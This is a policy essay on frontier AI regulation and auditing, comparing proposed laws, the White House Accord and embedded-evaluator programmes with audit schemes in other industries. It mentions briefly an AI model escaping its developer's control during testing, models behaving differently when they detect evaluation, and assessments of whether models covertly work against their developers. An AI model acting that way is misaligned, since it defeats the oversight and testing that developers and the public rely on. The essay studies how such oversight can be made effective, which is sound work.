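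Suppose every covered company spends $20 million a year on compliance. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 4% for one that has just passed $500 million. A company with $400 million in revenue and a small research budget would not be covered and would pay nothing. So the bill would exempt most start-ups, and compliance would take the largest share of revenue from companies just above the threshold. A start-up with no revenue would be covered only if it spent over $1 billion on research, and the $20 million would then add at most 2% to that spending.

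That is a small barrier to entry compared with the cost of chips and researchers. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed dismissed concerns about entry barriers altogether because training runs already cost billions. Thresholds based on a company's size also remain suitable for longer than thresholds based on computing power, which becomes cheaper every year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a computing threshold set for today's frontier will eventually apply to much smaller firms.

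The charge would be stronger if the bill's details favoured Anthropic's way of doing business. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, but a developer of open-weight models often can't. A law requiring such monitoring would burden the rivals that do most to keep prices down. Anthropic may also gain from a law that makes its competitors do what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. But the public also gains if those practices are good.

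The draft's limits on the government are more worrying. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order directly.

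After the Hugging Face breach, for example, the department would have had to convince a judge that a further attack could foreseeably do more than $1 billion in damage. Amodei has predicted much greater damage from future agents, so the department might have succeeded, but probably not quickly. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The bill would therefore do little to keep newcomers out, but it could protect every large developer, including Anthropic, from stricter state laws and regulators who could act faster.

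This is an early private draft, and Congress may change all of it. A judge's approval also serves the legitimate aim of protecting companies from a government that might suspend a model for political reasons.

### Whether weak rules protect them

The opposite charge is that companies protect themselves by keeping rules weak. The subtitle of Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* says that weak regulation is as bad as none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, say for hospitals. In this model, if a regulator sets a low minimum safety standard for the specialist alone, the final product can end up even less safe than with no regulation. The likely reason is that the first company can spend less on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the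 difference.

With suitable standards for both, safety and performance can both improve, because each company can count on the other to do its part.

AI companies have asked for a kind of regulation that can backfire. Three of the experts told Wei and colleagues that companies wanted rules for particular uses rather than for general-purpose models. At the Senate hearings, IBM's Christina Montgomery called this "precision regulation". IBM reasonably argues that the same model is riskier in a hospital than in a video game. But the hospital's supplier can't fix a dangerous ability that the original developer trained into the model, and use-based rules would not cover a model that escapes during the developer's own tests. The finding that such regulation can backfire comes from a theoretical model of two companies, and nobody has tested it on a real law.

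Voluntary rules are the weakest kind, and companies can change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Some experts feared that such promises would set the agenda for later laws, and this has partly happened. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them decide most of the contents. However, companies can now be fined for breaking their published frameworks, whereas they risked only embarrassment for breaking a voluntary promise.

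*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary private certification scheme, overseen by government, that would protect developers who join from lawsuits for damages over customers' misuse of their models. The value of this protection limits how strict the scheme can be. A developer that expects such lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year would pay $10 million for certification, but it would refuse to meet a standard that costs $60 million unless it expected some other benefit. It would refuse even if the stricter standard prevented $500 million of harm to other people.

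The scheme would also remove some of the lawsuits on which Dickinson relies. If certifiers were lax, an injured person would have neither a strong regulator nor a court to turn to. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom between certifiers, and it could improve on the status quo where lawsuits rarely succeed. Whether it protects the public or the companies would depend on how willing the government was to close a lenient certifier that every developer liked.

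Current evidence better supports the view that AI companies seek weak rules than the view that they seek strict ones. SB 1047 failed, RAISE lost its ban on dangerous releases, and Europe postponed duties that companies disliked. No government has passed a frontier AI law that visibly keeps small developers out. This fits Carpenter and Moss's expectation that firms more often unite to weaken rules than to keep competitors out.

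### How much of this is capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the companies' control of regulation threatens the rule of law. There are some reasons in the record to doubt that the companies have that much control.

AI companies often want different things. Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, while Leading the Future and Public First Action have backed opposing approaches to AI policy. This rivalry gives legislators more than one source of technical advice and makes it harder for any company to present its own interest as the industry's view. It helps legislators less when the companies agree. For example, the companies have all preferred national rules to a patchwork of state ones, and the largest developers also asked for legal room to coordinate on safety.

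Governments have also passed laws over the industry's objections. The European Union adopted binding rules for general-purpose models, and New York and California regulated frontier developers while the White House was trying to stop the states from doing so. All three laws are weaker than their strongest drafts, but legislators weaken bills to fix flaws or win votes as well as in response to industry pressure.

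Companies clearly tried to change most of these laws, and the changes often helped the companies. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires harm to the public, which nobody has shown, partly because some of the laws are not yet in force. Anthropic's effect on SB 1047, for example, is well documented, but the bill never became law, so it could not have helped or harmed anyone.

The best evidence of possible capture concerns chips. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump's administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months and had built a close relationship with Trump. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. When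 Huang left his post in November 2026, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and the board agreed.

The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and in November it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist and tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. Selling the chips could also have been an honest policy choice, since some officials believed sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Still, one company's access to the president may have influenced policy more than all the public comments Tran and colleagues counted. Democrats in Congress plan to investigate, and their access to internal records could settle questions that outsiders can answer only by inference.

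An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had been under way for weeks. If the companies fully controlled the FTC, it would be unlikely to investigate them. But the agency answers to a president who has promised never to "stifle" AI, and it can close an inquiry without acting. If it finds that a developer misled the public about safety, the penalty it seeks will be better evidence of its independence than its decision to investigate.

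## Who checks the developers: paid auditors, industry self-policing and the White House Accord

Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would require outside audits, and six companies have already promised to undergo them under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Whether an audit protects anyone depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sees the result and what happens to a company that fails. Other industries have handled these questions in different ways, and economists have measured some of the results.

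### Checkers who compete for customers

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays a rating agency to grade how likely it is to repay. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the American market, and politicians often called for more competition. Competition increased from the late 1990s as a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly, partly by merging with smaller agencies.

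*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) treats Fitch's growth as a natural experiment. Fitch gained more market share in some industries than in others, so the paper compares the two older agencies' ratings across those industries, using data from 1995 to 2006. Where Fitch's share rose, the older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default.

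The ratings became less informative as they rose, which should not have happened if they rose only because the companies had become safer. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because Fitch did not expand at random and something else may have changed in the industries where it grew.

Car inspections have a similar problem. In New York State, private garages test whether a car's exhaust meets the legal limit. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The state restricted what garages could charge, so they had little room to compete on price but could compete on leniency.

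In both markets, the customer pays for a check that protects other people. A driver wants to pass the emissions test, but other people breathe the fumes. A developer about to launch a model also wants to pass, so having more evaluators to choose from could make evaluations more lenient.

Under the certification scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. That might produce better methods, but a lenient certifier would be hard to spot, because nobody can check an evaluator's record on catastrophes the way investors can compare old credit ratings with later defaults.

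### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state's regulator. The plants used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly selected about half for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

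- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, about a fifth of them;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

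Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so better incentives explain the change, rather than better auditors. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with how much plants differ from each other. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

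This is the best evidence on how to pay for an audit, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. But they introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The changes probably support each other. If an auditor expects to gain $1,000 in future business from a false report, and engineers recheck one reading in five, the penalty for a false report must exceed $5,000 to deter him. If the plant has no say in who audits it next year, it can't reward him with future business, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

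The plants cleaned up because the regulator read the reports and could punish the plants, in serious cases by closing them. Without that threat, even honest reports would have given them no reason to buy filters. Auditing pollution is also easier than auditing AI. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model would try to escape its developer's control.

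### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches the operators at work and grades the plant, and the chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others.

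According to the sociologist Joseph Rees in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), companies accepted this from their peers because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Each company therefore had reason to worry about the worst operator. The companies' joint insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

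INPO could also rely on a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, when its own criticism was not enough. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board to condemn the company's management, and the senior executives responsible left.

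American reactors became more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and no group of reactors stayed outside INPO for comparison. Both INPO and the commission also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

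In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, safety and communication with local communities. Members assessed their own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association neither required independent inspections nor punished members that fell short.

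*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more for their size were also more likely to join, so some may have joined more for the programme's reputation than for its discipline. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) adjusted for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

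Of the two programmes, only INPO's seems to have worked, most likely because its inspectors did not work for the plants they inspected and a bad grade had consequences. A poorly run reactor cost its owner more in insurance, embarrassed its chief executive in front of his peers and might attract a regulator with the power to close it. A chemical company that ignored the codes, by contrast, kept its membership. Fear that one company's disaster would ruin everyone's reputation can't explain the difference, because both industries shared it. Nor can publicity, because INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential.

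AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in that they are few and a disaster at one would hurt them all. But when INPO began, most electricity companies had local monopolies, so a company lost nothing by showing a neighbour's engineers how it ran its plant. AI developers compete for the same customers. Sending OpenAI's engineers to inspect Anthropic's training runs would reveal commercial secrets and could help the two companies collude. The American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended in 2011 that oil companies create a body like INPO, and it also saw competition between them as an obstacle. Inspectors for AI would probably have to come from outside the industry.

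### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of five companies, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls:

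1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

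Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Each company picks and pays its own auditor. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The auditor reports to the board committee, the company does not have to publish anything, and there are no penalties.

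On all four questions, the accord is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO, although it requires an outside auditor, which Responsible Care originally did not. Involving a board committee is better than leaving the matter to managers, because directors who ignore a written warning may have to explain themselves to shareholders or a court. But directors also answer for the company's profits, and the person they would have to overrule may be a founder who controls the votes.

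The accord's lack of penalties may matter less if other laws apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a developer that advertised audits it did not carry out would risk enforcement. The developer could avoid this risk by hiring an undemanding auditor, because the accord sets no standard for what a proper audit includes.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she stands to gain if companies have to use accredited auditors. Her question still seems a good one, because engineers who repeated the auditors' measurements were an important part of the Gujarat reform, and nobody has a similar job under the accord.

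Government officials met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Fixed dates make delays easier to spot, but the order is odd, because the deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for setting the minimum standards.

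### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on things nobody can learn from the model alone, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the breach did happen during OpenAI's own testing, as Apollo's argument assumes.

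Amodei and Sam Altman both promised in September to give evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to do this with METR, the non-profit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

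Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed. This protects trade secrets while making it embarrassing for Anthropic to use redactions to hide bad news. The arrangement may be the result of hard bargaining. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

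Anthropic does not give every evaluator these rights. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier for now. An evaluator that hopes to move up from the lowest tier has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

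### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table lists their tasks, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and limits reported there and in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
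|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and selects the staff that assessors may speak to |
| Goodfire | How models behave during training runs | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
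| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The work is narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also reports that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of the assessors' teams. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on the approved list.

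That last rule could do the most damage. In the case of the 737 MAX, Boeing's own representative knew about the danger but the regulator did not. An OpenAI engineer with a similar worry would have to raise it through a channel that his employer can watch. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

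Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning that pledge. The accord requires much less, so a company can say it has kept the accord even if it falls short of a stronger promise.

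The assessors did win one important right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six, who will spend four months at OpenAI, may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Readers will therefore be able to tell whether a clean report came from people who saw everything or people who saw little, which they could not do with the audits in Gujarat before the reform.

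Even with full access, the assessors would be short of time and staff. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The FAA employed far more people and was still short of time and staff in its oversight of Boeing.

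### What the developer still controls

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to models. Refusing payment removes the incentive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. But an evaluator of frontier AI also needs access, which only the developer can give. A non-profit that built its reputation on access to OpenAI would lose a great deal if OpenAI did not invite it back.

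Both companies also choose their evaluators. This is less worrying while they choose critics with a reputation to protect, such as METR, which has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. The risk would grow if embedded assessments became routine and a dozen firms competed for the contracts, because those firms would then be in the same position as the garages in New York.

A bad report has no automatic consequences at either company, but it could still be expensive if other people act on it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Lawsuits give developers a reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep evaluators away from the evidence. INPO dealt with this by keeping its reports confidential. Another option is a law requiring developers to give evaluators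 access, so that a developer could not protect itself in court by looking less closely.

### Three state bills

Legislators in California and Illinois have proposed different ways to organise the checking.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembles the private certification scheme above. The attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer could use its certificate in its defence if someone sued it over harm from its model. A developer that failed certification would therefore lose more than it would under the White House Accord. But developers would choose between certifiers, so a certifier that was too strict could lose customers. The attorney general would have to withdraw approval from lenient certifiers, but probably wouldn't know which ones were lenient until something went wrong. Repeating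 a random sample of their tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would give the state earlier warning.

AB 1405, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enrol with the state, let people report their misconduct, and restrict both their financial ties to the companies they audit and their freedom to take jobs there. These are sensible rules against the crudest conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose the more lenient of two enrolled auditors, even if neither owned shares in it.

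A legal duty to undergo outside audits, as in Illinois' SB 315, would stop developers from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but it is not enough by itself. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and under the old system they missed most of the plants that broke the limit. The important details in any such law are who picks the auditor, whether the state sees the full report and whether it can act on it.

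A legislature could copy Gujarat more closely. Developers would pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, so that the cost did not shut out small firms. A public body would assign each developer an evaluator at random from an approved list and send a second evaluator to repeat some of the work. The main obstacle is that few organisations can do this work. With only four or five on the list, a developer would soon know all of them, and random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat. Established companies might also try to influence who got onto the list.

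### Safer work at a faster pace

Gan uses the model of three racing labs to calculate what would happen if the audits succeeded and every developer did much more for safety. Without that change, the labs devote 5% of their computing power to safety and run a 75% risk of catastrophe.

| Safety share of computing power | Research share chosen by racing labs | Risk with racing labs | Risk under a common rule on speed |
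|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Making every lab spend five times as much on safety lowers the risk only to 53.6%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster, as they did when safety research became more productive. At a safety share of 25%, they put all their remaining computing power into research and leave none for customers.

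Most of the remaining risk comes from how fast the labs were already going, and from the assumption that each extra unit of safety computing achieves less than the one before. By Gan's formulas, the risk would still have been about 46% if the labs had kept their research share at 50%. Speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because each lab could still choose its own speed and would gain just as much from arriving first. Turning the four layers into law would not change this. Still, a fall from 75% to 53.6% would be an enormous benefit if the numbers were right, and developers could achieve it without agreeing to restrict output.

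Gan's model also leaves out the most useful thing an auditor can do, which is to discover that a particular AI model is dangerous. Gan treats an audit as a way to get more or better safety research. If the law made a developer stop until it had fixed the problem an auditor found, the audit would also limit speed, at least for that model, but under the accord the auditor can only tell the board.
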